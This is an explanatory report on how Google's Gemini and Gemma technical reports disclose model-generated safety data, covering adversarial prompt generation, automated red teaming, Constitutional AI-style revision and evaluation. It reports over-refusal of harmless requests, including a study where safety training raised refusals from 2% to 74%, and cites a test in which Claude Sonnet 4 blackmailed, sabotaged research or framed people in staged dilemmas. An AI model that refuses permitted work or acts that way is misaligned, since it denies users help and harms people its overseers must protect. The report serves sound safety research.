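# Model-generated safety data in Google's Gemini and Gemma technical reports

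## The Gemini and Gemma reports and the basics of safety training

Google develops two families of large language models, Gemini and Gemma, and publishes technical reports on how it builds them. Part of that work is teaching a model how to respond to harmful requests, such as a request for instructions on making a weapon. The teaching material consists of requests, answers, and judgements about which answers are better, and Google discloses in the reports that language models helped to produce it. Researchers call training or test material synthetic data when a model has written it instead of a person. The disclosures are often only a sentence or two long, and they leave open what the models made, which model made it, and who checked the result.

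### Two families, six reports

Gemini is the closed family, meaning that Google keeps the weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour, on its own servers. People use the models through the Gemini app, and developers can also use them through Google AI Studio and the cloud service Vertex AI. The Gemini Team's first report, *Gemini* (2023), describes the first generation, Gemini 1.0. The team published it in December 2023 and later revised it. The team's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), published in July, also covers the 2.0 models. Both reports describe older systems than those Google now offers. *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the release of a fourth-generation model on 10 November 2026.

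Gemma is Google's open family of models. Google publishes the weights, so anyone can download a model, run it on their own hardware and train it further. The Gemma Team at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, has written a report for each main generation. *Gemma* (2024) appeared in March and introduced models with 2 and 7 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns during training. *Gemma 2* (2024) followed in August with sizes up to 27 billion, and the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) added image input the next March. *Introducing Gemma 4 on Google Cloud* (Seroter, 2026) announced the release of the Gemma 4 models on 2 April, and the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) followed in July.

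The Gemini and Gemma models are related, though the reports are vague about how closely. The Gemma Team wrote that the first generation of Gemma used architectures, data and training recipes "inspired by" Gemini, and that it designed the third together with the Gemini models. Google wrote in its announcement, *Gemma 4*, that the fourth is based on the research and technology behind Gemini 3. A description of Gemini's safety training is therefore a reasonable guide to what Google knew how to do when it built a given Gemma model, but it does not prove that the Gemma Team did the same thing.

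Training data also matters more when a model is released openly, because the downloaded model's protection is whatever caution training has put into its weights. When a model runs on Google's servers, the company can put filters around it and change them at any time. *Gemma* concedes that a downloaded model lacks this layer of defence, that nobody can prevent a bad actor from retraining it, and that a release is irreversible.

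### From a prompt to a trained model

During pre-training, a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of web pages, books and code. Google filters some harmful material out of this collection. The model develops consistent habits about which questions to answer, and how, only in post-training, a shorter phase that uses curated examples and feedback. The Gemini Team does most of its safety work in this phase.

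One mild request can show how the phase works. *Gemini* includes a query from a user who wants a website landing page that says the Earth is flat, has good imagery and looks credible. The report presents this as a query the team tested, not as a training example, so the steps below are a hypothetical account of how the phase would handle such a request.

Post-training starts with prompts, the inputs to which the model must learn to respond. The Gemini Team drew them from vendors, licensed third-party sources and "synthetic approaches". The flat-Earth request could have come from a contractor, or from a language model that an engineer had asked for requests seeking persuasive falsehoods. For safety training, the team wants "harm-inducing queries", meaning requests likely to draw a policy-breaking answer from an unprotected model. Later reports usually call these adversarial prompts. The same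 prompt datasets are the basis for the example answers and the ratings, and they also go directly into reinforcement learning. If they include no prompts about pseudoscientific web pages, the model gets no practice with such pages at any stage.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate a good response to each prompt. A human expert may write that response, or a model may generate it, with a person revising or reviewing it "in some cases". This implies that in other cases model-generated answers entered the training set without a person reading them, and the team doesn't say how common either case is. This describes post-training in general. For harmful requests, the team adds a recipe loosely based on Constitutional AI, a method in which a model revises answers against written principles.

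The team then gathers ratings of several answers the model gives to the flat-Earth request. One answer might be the page as requested, another a one-line refusal, and a third a refusal to present the claim as fact with an offer to help write a satire. A human rater compares them and marks the better one. These recorded choices are called preference data. The Gemini Team collects them partly because, for many capabilities, choosing between two answers is easier than writing an ideal one. It also found that the value of the ratings depends heavily on which prompts it selects and how it samples the candidate answers. Models therefore shape this stage even when every rater is human, because raters can only choose among the answers the model produced. A model can also do the comparing in place of the human rater.

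The team uses the preference data to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score meant to match human raters' judgment. The reward model replaces the raters in the last stage because that stage produces too many answers for people to read.

That last stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the model towards answers that score highly. For the flat-Earth request, it would move towards the kind of reply raters had favoured in similar cases. The "human feedback" is the ratings that people gave earlier. The Gemini Team describes a loop in which reinforcement learning keeps pushing at the limits of the reward model while new evaluations and ratings improve it. The team put its safety-specific preference data into the same mixture that trains the overall reward model.

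By 2025 models had taken on more of the checking. *Gemini 2.5* reports that a key focus since Gemini 1.5 had been using the model itself to assist in SFT, reward modelling and reinforcement learning, to make quality control more efficient. The Gemini Team also added a Critic, a prompted model that grades answers against a written rubric during reinforcement learning. Whether a model wrote an answer is therefore a separate question from whether a model approved it.

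### What counts as a good answer

Neither a person nor a model can label an answer as safe without a standard. Google's is its safety policy, a written list of content that its models should not produce. The 2025 version has six entries:

- child sexual abuse and exploitation
- hate speech
- dangerous content, such as promoting suicide or giving instructions for activities that could cause real-world harm
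- harassment
- sexually explicit content
- medical advice that runs contrary to scientific or medical consensus

The lists in the other reports overlap with this one but don't match it. *Gemini* lists child abuse material, hate speech, harassment, dangerous content and malicious content as policy areas, and also mentions guidelines on bias and neutrality. *Gemma 2* and the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* share a list that folds harassment into hate speech and adds the disclosure of personal information that could lead to harm, such as Social Security numbers. The list in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* has five entries and omits medical advice and personal information, although the team says it filtered certain personal information out of the training data. A shorter published list doesn't necessarily mean a narrower internal policy, but "policy violation" may not mean quite the same thing from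 one report to the next.

A model can satisfy a list of prohibitions by refusing everything. The Gemini Team noted in 2023 that a bare refusal citing a policy is harmless but unhelpful, and *Gemini 2.5* adds two positive aims to the prohibitions. The model should fulfil the user's request, and it should refuse only if no response can serve the user's goals without breaking policy. When it must refuse, it should do so respectfully and without assumptions about the user's intent. Under these aims, over-refusal, which means declining a request the model could have answered within policy, counts as an error. The team therefore makes corrected example answers both when a model breaks a policy and when it refuses although a helpful, compliant answer exists.

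The flat-Earth request is an awkward case for these standards. An older version of Bard, as Google's chatbot was then called, wrote the page and described a flat disc surrounded by a wall of ice. The newer Gemini model called the project "ethically questionable", recommended scientific sources, and advised that a satirical page should carry clear disclaimers. The team labelled the second reply safer and more helpful, in line with a 2023 guideline favouring neutral answers grounded in authoritative, consensus facts. Yet a flat-Earth web page falls under none of the six prohibitions of 2025, and Gemini's reply reproaches the user before establishing what the page is for, then doesn't provide one. Someone writing example answers under the later aims might reasonably produce something different, perhaps a draft that is openly satirical or one that reports what believers claim. Example answers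 reflect the standard in force when they were written, so people or models have to rewrite them when it changes.

### Why let a model write the data

That need for rewriting is one argument for synthetic data. Scattered remarks in *Gemini* suggest others, though the report does not combine them into a formal case. Harm-inducing queries are a "smaller slice" of what users ask, according to *Gemini*, so ordinary traffic yields few of them, and fewer still in any particular combination of topic, language and task. Harmful requests also change constantly. *Gemini* reports that it is often logistically difficult to respond quickly to a newly discovered pattern while also making the fix work across other patterns. A model can produce hundreds of variations on a new pattern in the time a vendor needs to brief its writers.

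The work also affects the people who do it. Google gives its raters of harmful images specialised training, daily limits on how long they may rate such content, and access to wellbeing support. The team describes these safeguards for rating images, not for writing prompts, but writing abusive or dangerous requests all day is unpleasant too. Limits that protect workers also cap how much material they can produce.

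However, a model may write the harmful requests that its instructions suggest and miss the ones that real people send. The Gemini Team took this concern seriously in at least one case. When it built tests with images, it chose not to use machine-generated images because they might not capture the diversity of what users upload. Instead, it had experienced content moderators find pictures and write the questions. It let a model do most of the writing for text, although the same objection applies there. The reason may be that convincing text was easier to generate in 2023 than convincing pictures.

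### Training data and test data

Both of those examples concern test data, which is easy to confuse with training data in these reports. Training data changes a model's weights, while test data measures what the model does and should not change the weights. Google uses models to write both kinds and often describes them in similar words, sometimes a page apart.

The Gemini Team also divides its tests by who runs them. Developers run development evaluations while they train a model, and use the results to decide what to improve. A group outside the development team runs assurance evaluations, usually at the end of a major training run, to inform decisions about release. Developers learn the broad findings of the assurance evaluations but do not see the prompts, because a model trained on them could score well without having become safer in general.

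The text prompts for Gemini 1.0's development and assurance tests came from the same set. Human testers collected and verified starting examples for each category, and a highly capable language model expanded these into adversarial prompts in 12 languages. The team filtered and rewrote the results with human review, then split the set between development and assurance. Holding out half of such a set prevents a model from being trained on the exact test questions. It protects much less against gaps in what the generating model produces, because both halves would share them.

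*Gemma 2* and the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* both mention "a large number of synthetic adversarial user queries", with human raters who label the answers as violating policy or not. This is the passage most likely to cause confusion, because it sounds like a description of safety training but comes from the section on assurance evaluations. It establishes that a model wrote test questions and that people labelled the answers, but not who wrote the answers that Gemma learned from.

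The boundary between training and evaluation data is less clear in *Gemini 2.5*, because both draw on automated red teaming, in which models search for prompts that make a target model fail. The team uses the failures to build new training sets and new evaluation sets. A prompt from this process could end up in either, but the assurance prompts are kept separate.

The flat-Earth request is a test prompt, and it is weak evidence about the safety data because it is a single query that the developers chose to display. The two versions of Bard also differ in more than their safety training, since the older one ran on PaLM 2, an earlier Google model, and the newer one on Gemini Pro. Synthetic safety data, human-written examples and a better underlying model may each have contributed to the improved reply, and a side-by-side comparison cannot separate their effects.

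## Generating the harmful requests used in training

*Gemini* contains the fullest account of how Google assembled harmful requests for training, in a short passage. The Gemini Team first listed approximately 20 harm types under its safety policies, but names only hate speech, ungrounded medical advice and suggestions of dangerous behaviour. It then applied the list across "a wide variety of use cases", meaning jobs someone might give a chatbot, such as drafting an email or writing code.

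### Three sources of queries

Policy experts and engineers wrote some of the queries themselves, based on failures they had already seen. These queries target weaknesses the model has shown, but they cover only the ones someone noticed.

The team also prompted "high-capability language models" to write queries, using a policy-based instruction and seed keywords. For hate speech, the keywords might describe a particular demographic group. The instruction specifies the kind of harm, and the keywords keep the model from using its default targets. Changing the keywords produces new queries with almost no extra work.

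The remaining source was automated red teaming, which keeps queries that have already drawn a violating answer from the target model. When an expert or a prompted model writes a new query, by contrast, the target may already answer it well.

The Gemini Team doesn't give the size of the resulting dataset, the share from each source or the names of the generating models, so experts could have written most of it or very little. The team says that when it later chose queries for preference data, it again used both observed failures and its overall list of policy categories. The list is meant to catch problems nobody has seen yet.

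### An invented example of coverage

A systematic list of harmful requests soon becomes too long for a team of writers to cover. With 20 harm types, 10 use cases and 12 languages, there are 20 × 10 × 12 = 2,400 combinations, or cells. One cell is medical misinformation in a Japanese social media post. The 20 harm types come from Google's training recipe, but the other numbers here and all the quantities below are invented.

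Suppose a vendor delivers 24,000 prompts, an average of ten per cell. The total is manageable, since 24 people writing 50 a day would finish in 20 working days. But suppose 60% of the prompts are in English, and writers in every language put half their effort into the three harm types they find easiest.

| Cells | Number of cells | Prompts | Prompts per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, three favoured harm types | 30 | 7,200 | 240 |
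| English, other harm types | 170 | 7,200 | 42 |
| Other languages, three favoured harm types | 330 | 4,800 | 15 |
| Other languages, other harm types | 1,870 | 4,800 | 2.6 |

More than three quarters of the cells get fewer than three prompts on average, while 30 cells get 240 each.

Both assumptions are plausible. In *STAR* (2024), Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues sorted conversations from several red-teaming projects into 20 clusters by subject. Three of the clusters, covering crime, help with malicious acts, and creative or sexually explicit writing, held 52% of the sample from a human red-teaming dataset published by Anthropic. They argue that testers who are free to choose drift towards familiar or easy attacks, and that hiring more testers may only produce more of the same attacks. As for language, *Amplify Initiative* (2025) describes a Google Research project with Makerere University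 in Uganda that set out to collect adversarial queries in African languages as well as English. More than 60% of the queries it collected were in English.

People can cover the range of harmful requests more evenly if they are told which kind to write. Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave such assignments to 225 red teamers, who produced 8,360 conversations. Software generated each person's instructions, which specified the rule to break, how hard to push, the use case to imitate and, for some rules, the demographic group to target. Much of the evenness that people credit to synthetic data therefore comes from assigning topics, which also works with human writers. A model makes it easy to carry out 24,000 such assignments.

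An even grid still doesn't reflect what people ask. In the same comparison, help with malicious acts made up 21% of the Anthropic sample but only 0.4% of real conversations that users had flagged for bad model behaviour. Users flag conversations for many reasons, including needless refusals, so the second figure doesn't measure how often people seek such help. But the gap suggests that red teamers' favourite subjects are a poor guide to the problems ordinary users have.

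### What a generator repeats

*Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation* (Davidson, Seguin and colleagues, 2026) describes how examples sampled from a model without a plan cluster around the most common versions of a subject and miss the edge cases. Its system, Simula, has a model break the subject into taxonomies, which are trees of categories and subcategories, and then samples combinations from them. If there are 200 combinations, a dataset of 100 examples can cover at most half of them.

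A larger budget removes that limit but can lead to mode collapse, in which the examples a model writes from identical requirements grow more alike as it writes more of them. Ten prompts in a cell may then contain only three distinct ideas. Davidson and colleagues reduce the repetition by asking for several scenarios at once and keeping only some. For very large datasets, they show the model its earlier attempts.

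The categories can also be incomplete. When Davidson and colleagues compared model-made taxonomies with those of human experts, Simula recovered an average of 78% of the experts' categories on conceptual subjects, against 50% when a model simply listed categories. It also proposed many relevant categories that the experts had left out. But if "hate speech" has no branch for a group that people in some country routinely abuse, sampling more from the existing branches won't add one. Expert-written queries and red teaming can fill such gaps because neither has to start from the taxonomy.

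### AART, a published version of the method

Google has published a detailed example of how to prompt a model for adversarial queries. Radharapu, Robinson and colleagues (2023), in *AART*, short for AI-Assisted Red-Teaming, built a pipeline with four steps:

1. Developers decide which dimensions matter, such as type of harm, text format and region, and ask a model to list values for each.
2. They prune the lists and decide how many examples to make of each kind.
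3. A model receives a combination of values and writes prompts to match. It must also explain why each prompt is harmful and how it fits the region and format.
4. Developers review the results, using the values and explanations attached to each prompt as labels.

In a demonstration, Radharapu and colleagues generated prompts about dangerous and illegal activities to test an imagined text-writing product with users around the world. They ran the writing step twice for each activity, each time with three formats and three regions drawn at random, which produced 3,269 prompts. They deliberately skipped the pruning, and the lists contained errors that a person should remove. When asked for the most dangerous crimes and illegal activities, the model included circuses, landfills and horse racing. It also listed both "kidnapping" and "kidnappings", and one of its supposed text formats was a sentence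 introducing further examples.

The finished prompts favored some regions, activities and formats despite the random draws. Five regions, including Mexico and Micronesia, made up 53.4% of region mentions, and five activities, including cockfighting, made up 31.6% of activity mentions. How-to guides appeared in 5% of the queries, while 13 other formats appeared in only one query each. These counts rely partly on keywords, so they miss indirect references, such as a prompt that names a city instead of its region. Radharapu and colleagues also read 120 prompts and judged 92.5% of them good enough for adversarial testing. Nearly all matched the intended activity and region, but only 85% made sensible use of a format. A common fault was replacing the format with a stock opening about getting away with the crime.

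This method closely resembles the Gemini Team's combination of policy instructions and seed keywords, and the timing is consistent with the team having used AART. In November 2023, a few weeks before Google released Gemini 1.0, Meier-Hellstern (2023) wrote in *Responsible AI at Google Research* that Google had moved from making adversarial data by hand to using several tools based on language models, including AART. But neither *Gemini* nor *Gemini 2.5* confirms that the Gemini Team used it, and Radharapu and colleagues designed it for test data. Meier-Hellstern also describes checks on whether a query is openly adversarial or looks innocent but still leads to a harmful answer. Adding that distinction to the invented grid would double it to 4,800 cells.

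Google did adapt AART for training data in *ShieldGemma* (2024), which presents a set of safety classifiers, built on Gemma 2, that label whether text violates policy. The ShieldGemma Team used Gemini as the default generator to make 50,000 user inputs, spread evenly over harm types, topics and use cases, plus 50,000 pairs of prompts and answers, all in English. Another 20,000 examples came from a loop in which one model criticised a batch for being too repetitive or too easy and another wrote new examples to address the criticism. The team then added 14,000 examples from an existing Anthropic dataset for variety. From this pool of 134,000, it kept 15,000 for human rating after dropping near-duplicates and most of the examples that an earlier Gemma model could classify easily.

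Google's more recent tool of this kind is Simula. *Designing synthetic datasets for the real world* (Davidson and Harkous, 2026) reports that Simula is the main source of synthetic data for Gemini's safety classifiers. Those classifiers are separate from the Gemini model that writes the answers, so we can't tell from this where that model's training prompts come from.

### How much people review

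The Gemini Team describes query generation most clearly for its text test prompts, which a language model expanded from human-verified seeds. The team improved the set over several rounds of filtering and rewriting with human review. The prompts covered use cases ranging from code generation to text editing.

People therefore checked the seed prompts before generation and reviewed the generated prompts afterwards. Checking the seeds matters because the model multiplies any errors in them, such as a wrong harm type label. The later review catches prompts that are garbled, repetitive or not adversarial. For child safety, a dedicated group of specialists developed the prompts.

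The Gemini Team doesn't state whether training queries went through the same review. It may have thought this less necessary because a bad training prompt is only one among many, whereas a bad test prompt distorts a published score. But the errors could add up. Radharapu and colleagues found that 7.5% of the prompts in their small sample were unsuitable, and at that rate 1,800 of the 24,000 invented prompts would be too. Some would only waste effort, but others would be innocent requests labelled as harmful, and if the example answers declined them, the model would learn to over-refuse. The ShieldGemma Team warned that its generator was not guaranteed to produce violating examples, so it had three people label each example it kept and used the majority label.

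It is also unclear whether the model wrote the test prompts directly in each of the 12 languages or translated them from English. The team did use machine translation for ordinary training data in the developer version of Gemini. It filtered out requests that make no sense in another language, such as one for a poem in iambic pentameter. At least three people then rated each translated prompt and response, and the team kept the pair only if most raters found the translation accurate. The team describes no such checks for harmful queries.

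### Local topics

The Gemini Team used experts in each locale, meaning a language together with its region, to identify the topics that mattered there for safety fine-tuning data. The team gives the example of hate speech, which differs between American English and Japanese in both its vocabulary and the groups it is likely to target. Even accurate translations of American queries would therefore train the Japanese model on American prejudices.

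The experts chose topics, but the team doesn't say who then wrote the queries. The topics may plausibly have become the seed keywords for a model. That would save work, but a request on a local topic might still not sound convincing to local people.

The alternative is to have local people write all the queries, as in *Amplify Initiative*. The project's researchers picked subjects relevant to Ghana, Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria and Uganda, then trained nurses, teachers, lawyers, religious leaders and other specialists to write the queries. An app warned them when a query was too similar to an existing one. The 155 contributors produced 8,091 queries in seven languages, with references to customs, ethnic groups and laws that a general-purpose model might never include. However, 2,076 of the queries were about health and 1,469 about education, and the whole collection is about a third the size of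 the invented vendor order. The project came later, and Google hasn't said that it used the queries for Gemini.

*How I Aligned Your Model*, published in October 2026, suggests that large synthetic datasets still have little variety in local detail. It describes multilingual safety data made by filling the blanks in request templates. In its two datasets, most of the harmful fills used a name or thing that occurred only once in its language. The blanks for local references were far more repetitive, because the generator drew from a pool of a few dozen references per language. The larger dataset had only about two distinct local references for every 100 blanks.

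### Images that people found

The Gemini Team relied on content moderators for its image tests because it doubted that generated images would be varied enough. For video, it used an internal group of more than 1,000 employees, who represented 39 countries and regions and more than 85 languages. After the first image tests produced violating answers, the team listed sourcing diverse images among the research problems it still had to solve.

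*ShieldGemma 2* (2025), from another Google team, introduces a classifier for sexual, dangerous and violent images, and the team generated harmful images to train it. They built taxonomies of topics, contexts, regions and visual styles, combined them into image descriptions, and used Google's Imagen models to produce about 10,000 images per policy. They also added 120,000 real images from the web to improve the classifier's performance on real pictures, so the concern from 2023 remained. Generated images were relevant training data because the classifier is also meant to screen them. The Gemini Team was testing answers to images that users upload, so its decision not to generate images was the safer choice for that purpose.

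### Prompt sourcing in Gemini 2.5

According to *Gemini 2.5*, the Gemini Team found adversarial prompts for supervised fine-tuning either by using "existing models and tools" to probe Gemini for weaknesses or through human interactions that uncovered harmful behaviour. The prompts for reward modelling and reinforcement learning came from exchanges between a person and a model or between two models.

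In the 2023 recipe, a model could write a query from a policy and a keyword without interacting with the model it was meant to train. The 2025 account describes probing and interaction, which tie the prompts more closely to Gemini's current failures. The team typically refines the process from one version of the model to the next. It also looked for over-refusals, which requires prompts that sound risky but aren't, and a list of harm types alone would not supply those.

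When two models generate the prompts together, a prompt can enter the set without anyone reading it. Raters do see the prompts used for preference data, since they compare the answers. For the prompts paired with example answers, the team mentions humans revising the responses but doesn't mention anyone checking the prompts.

The Gemini 2.5 report also gives less detail about coverage. The team writes that it strives to cover its safety policies across common use cases, the same aim as in 2023, but it doesn't give the number of harm types or mention seed keywords or local experts. The team may well have kept all three. An outsider trying to reconstruct which combinations of policy, use case and language the requests covered would have the six policy headings, but no published list of use cases or languages.

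## Model-written and model-revised safe answers

Supervised fine-tuning on a harmful request requires a good answer for the model to imitate. For Gemini 1.0, people wrote some of these answers and a language model generated others, using a method the Gemini Team calls "loosely inspired" by Constitutional AI. Anthropic had published Constitutional AI, including its prompts, a year earlier. Google describes its own version in little more than a sentence, so Anthropic's paper is a better place to start.

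### Draft, critique, revise, train

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, set out to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers. They started with a model trained only to be helpful, which would assist with nearly anything, and put each harmful request through four steps:

1. The model drafted an answer. When a user wanted to get into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended an app.
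2. The researchers asked the model to identify ways in which its answer was harmful, unethical or illegal. It replied that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might break the law.
3. They asked it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content. The new version advised against the hacking and warned of legal trouble.
4. They joined the revised answer to the original request, left out the draft and the critique, and fine-tuned a pre-trained model on the pair.

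Each principle in the constitution consists of the instructions for steps 2 and 3, and there were 16 principles. Bai and colleagues ran the critique and revision four times for each request, choosing a principle at random each time. They had 182,831 requests, of which people wrote 42,496 and a model wrote the rest, so the process produced about 731,000 revised answers. They trained on the revisions from every round and mixed in ordinary helpful answers to keep the model useful.

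The first revision usually removed most of the harm, and later ones made less noticeable changes. Models trained on human ratings scored each successive revision as more harmless but less helpful. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and large models revised almost as well without them. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques because they might show some of the model's reasoning. Adding principles made the answers more varied but no more harmless.

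The model trained only on revised answers was more harmful than one trained on people's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness. It became the less harmful of the two only after further reinforcement learning based on a model's own comparisons. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Anthropic's Claude still critiques and revises its own responses during training.

### Google's version

For Gemini 1.0, the team put "variants of Google's content policy language" into the prompt as constitutions. A model then revised answers and chose between several candidates. The constitution varied by query type. For sensitive controversies such as elections, it encouraged the model to stay neutral.

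This matching differs from Anthropic's method, which drew principles at random and might pair a request about wifi with a principle about racism. Matching requires knowing each query's type. A query that a model wrote from a policy instruction already has that label, but a mislabelled query gets the wrong rule. Google also chose between candidate answers when making its example answers, whereas Bai and colleagues had a model compare answers only in the reinforcement stage. Bai and colleagues showed their model worked examples of critiques and revisions, while the Gemini Team used "zero-shot" reasoning, in which the model followed the instructions without examples.

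"Loosely inspired" leaves most of the other details open. The Gemini Team doesn't name the model that revised the answers, or say whether it was the model in training or a larger one. It doesn't mention a separate critique, or give the number of revision rounds or the rule for choosing a candidate. It also doesn't say what share of the answers people wrote, so the model could have contributed anything from a supplement to nearly the whole set.

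*Beyond Preferences* (2026), an academic project that fine-tuned a Mistral model on revised answers, includes its full templates and training settings, which affect what a model learns. The revision template contains instructions to address only the critique, refuse unsafe requests, and keep the answer "short and clear". A reader can predict from this that the dataset will have many brief refusals, but nobody outside Google can make a similar prediction about Gemini's data.

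It would also help to know what happened to queries the model never answered acceptably. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model wrote its own refusals to harmful political requests. With one attempt per prompt, 8,009 prompts dropped out, about a fifth of the pool. A strategy designed to retain difficult prompts lost only 79. A team that discards failures will therefore tend to remove the hardest requests from its training data, even if it generated them carefully.

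### An illustrative revision

In an invented example, a user asks whether the country should lower its voting age to 16 and wants a yes or no. The model's draft says yes and adds that the party opposing the change is afraid of young voters.

The query's type is "elections", so the revision prompt includes a rule against taking sides on contested political questions. The draft breaks that rule by giving a verdict and by attributing a motive to one party without evidence. The model writes two candidate replacements.

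Candidate A says it cannot discuss elections and suggests consulting an official website. Candidate B explains that people disagree about letting 16-year-olds vote partly because they weigh different things. Supporters argue that many 16-year-olds work and pay tax, and that voting early may form a habit. Opponents argue that most adult responsibilities begin at 18 and that younger teenagers may be easier to influence. It ends by offering to set out each party's stated position.

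Both candidates obey the neutrality rule, so a selection rule that checks only for violations could pick either, but one that also considers helpfulness should pick B. The team would then train the model on the original question paired with B, leaving the partisan draft out of the training data.

Candidate B still doesn't give the user the yes or no they wanted, which follows Google's guideline for questions without a consensus answer. But under the same guideline, answers should be grounded in consensus facts where they exist. If the user had asked whether 16-year-olds could legally vote in the last election, presenting two perspectives would be a mistake. Both questions would carry the label "elections", so the model has to tell them apart without relying on the label.

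### Why revisers drift towards refusal

Candidate A is harmless but unhelpful, and the Gemini Team calls balancing harmlessness and helpfulness a critical challenge. A refusal like this is the easiest revision to write, because a model told only to remove harm can always do so by deleting the whole answer.

Bai and colleagues' earlier assistant had learned to give evasive answers because the crowdworkers who rated it rewarded such answers. After receiving an objectionable request, it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. The researchers wanted their new assistant to explain its objections instead, and they found that revised answers were rarely evasive.

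Small models have more trouble with such revisions. *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (2025) tested whether several of them could turn blunt rejections into polite refusals with an explanation, and only R1-Llama did so consistently. *Constitution or Collapse?* (2025) tested the full Constitutional AI method on Llama 3-8B, an open model from Meta. Harmlessness improved by 40% but helpfulness fell by 9%, and the model showed signs of collapse, the deterioration that can follow when a model trains on its own poor output. The paper recommends having a stronger model check the revisions before training. Google may have used a much larger model for revisions in 2023, which would have made the problem milder.

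### Reasoning from the policy

The Gemini Team also had to respond to new kinds of harmful requests. For example, a model might stay neutral when asked about the voting age but take sides when asked for a poem about it. A team can fix this quickly by adding revised poems to the training data, but the model may still write partisan song lyrics.

The team responded by adding "more advanced chain-of-thought recipes" based on its safety policies. In chain-of-thought prompting, a model writes out intermediate reasoning before its answer. Here the reasoning is based on policy concepts instead of individual harmful examples. For the poem, the model might write that the user wants it to take a side on a contested election issue, and that the same rule applies in verse. The song can be handled with the same reasoning.

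*Gemini* contains no example of such a recipe and does not specify whether the model in training saw the reasoning or only the final answers. A later method, deliberative alignment, does include the reasoning. As Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) describe it in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, a reasoning model receives a request together with the policy for its harm category, then writes out its reasoning and an answer. A reward model filters the results. Developers then remove the policy text and train another model on the request, reasoning and answer, so that it learns to apply the policy without having it in the prompt. *STAR-1* (2025) provides an open set of policies for this purpose, one for each of eight harm categories, with an objective and rules for responding. These policies are probably the nearest public equivalent to Google's query-specific constitutions.

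Experiments on open models suggest that this kind of reasoning can matter a great deal. In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025) trained four models on several kinds of safe answer, including a fixed refusal with no reasoning and an answer that followed a template to assess the request against eight categories of harm. They measured how often harmful requests succeeded, averaging over plain requests and two methods of attack.

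| Model | Before safety training | Fixed refusals | Category template |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.3% | 63.3% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 60.0% | 34.7% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.0% | 1.3% | 2.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 52.0% | 26.7% | 2.7% |

The template worked on all four models, but fixed refusals did nothing for the smallest. On Qwen3-14B, fixed refusals worked slightly better than the template, but the model's score on a programming test fell from 63.9% to 25.9%. Training with the template also raised the share of harmless requests that the models wrongly refused, from at most 2.7% to between 6.0% and 14.7%. All four were reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. Gemini 1.0 was not, so its gains may have been smaller.

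Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic found a similar effect in *Teaching Claude Why*, which tested whether Claude Sonnet 4 would blackmail people, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime in staged dilemmas. Training on about 10,000 transcripts of good behaviour in similar dilemmas reduced the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. They then added instructions that led the model to discuss its ethics and values when writing the transcripts, and deleted the instructions before training. The rate fell to about 3%. In both projects, the models learned more from answers that gave reasons than from correct behaviour alone.

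### Requests with images

The Gemini Team observed that fine-tuning on answers to text-only requests was "ineffective" when a harmful request combined text with an image, so the team created separate multimodal datasets.

A hypothetical example shows why this might happen. The question "What can I mix this with to make it stronger?" is harmless next to a photo of coffee but dangerous next to a photo of bleach. If a model has learned caution mainly from the wording of requests, this wording won't trigger it. A reviser that reads only the text would have the same problem.

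The team doesn't explain why the text data failed or give a figure for how badly. It later saw "notable improvements" in its image tests, but other changes to the models may have contributed. It also doesn't say who or what wrote the multimodal answers. The policy-based recipe would have been harder to apply, because someone must identify a query's type before choosing its constitution. The team listed better tools for categorising harmful combinations of text and images among its research challenges.

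### Revising refusals in Gemini 2.5

The recipe in *Gemini 2.5* is still "loosely inspired by Constitutional AI", but the Gemini Team now describes it as a response to observed failures, including policy violations and needless refusals. The 2.0 models were substantially safer than the 1.5 models but refused a wide variety of harmless requests.

Safety data alone can cause over-refusal. In the experiment with political refusals, *Safety for Whom?* reports that training cut the average rate of unsafe answers from 26% to 0.1% but raised over-refusal on a standard test of harmless requests from 2% to 74%. The experiment used the open model Qwen3-8B and a dataset aimed at harmful politics, so these numbers do not transfer to Gemini, but they show how much a one-sided dataset can change a model's behavior.

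One cause of refusals of harmless requests is that models learn to react to particular words. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) gives the example of "inject", "drop" and "execute", which sound threatening in a safety dataset but are routine in database work. It proposes adding harmless requests that contain the same words. A set of 248 such examples gave a better balance of safety and helpfulness than about 22,000 general-purpose ones. Gemini 2.5's corrected refusals should have a similar effect. If the model refuses to explain how to drop a database table, a revised answer to that question directly targets the false association.

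The Gemini Team also uses "human intervention" to revise responses, so a person can notice mistakes that the model cannot. The team doesn't say whether people rewrite answers themselves, check the model's revisions, or handle only the difficult cases.

Automated evaluations check for side effects on safety and other abilities. Each time the team repeats the process, the new model shows failures that the last round of revision missed or created, and the team can write new examples for them. But a fault that neither people nor automated checks detect stays in the data, and if the newly trained model becomes the next reviser, it may pass the fault on again.

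### What a reviser misses

The main weakness of model-revised data is that a reviser can only correct errors it detects. In the voting-age example, Candidate B might have given supporters three sentences and opponents one. A reviser with the same slant could rate this as balanced, and the slanted answer would enter the training data as an example of neutrality.

Models are particularly poor at recognising their own errors. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed the same mistake either in a model's own answer or in the user's message and measured how often the model still reached the right result. Averaged over 14 open models, the success rate was 64.5% lower when the mistake appeared to be the model's own. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake removed most of that gap, which suggests that explicitly asking for a critique would also help. However, models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%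 of mistakes that models had made naturally and left uncorrected, even when Tsui presented these as coming from someone else. These were mathematical and factual errors, and models may find dangerous instructions easier to spot.

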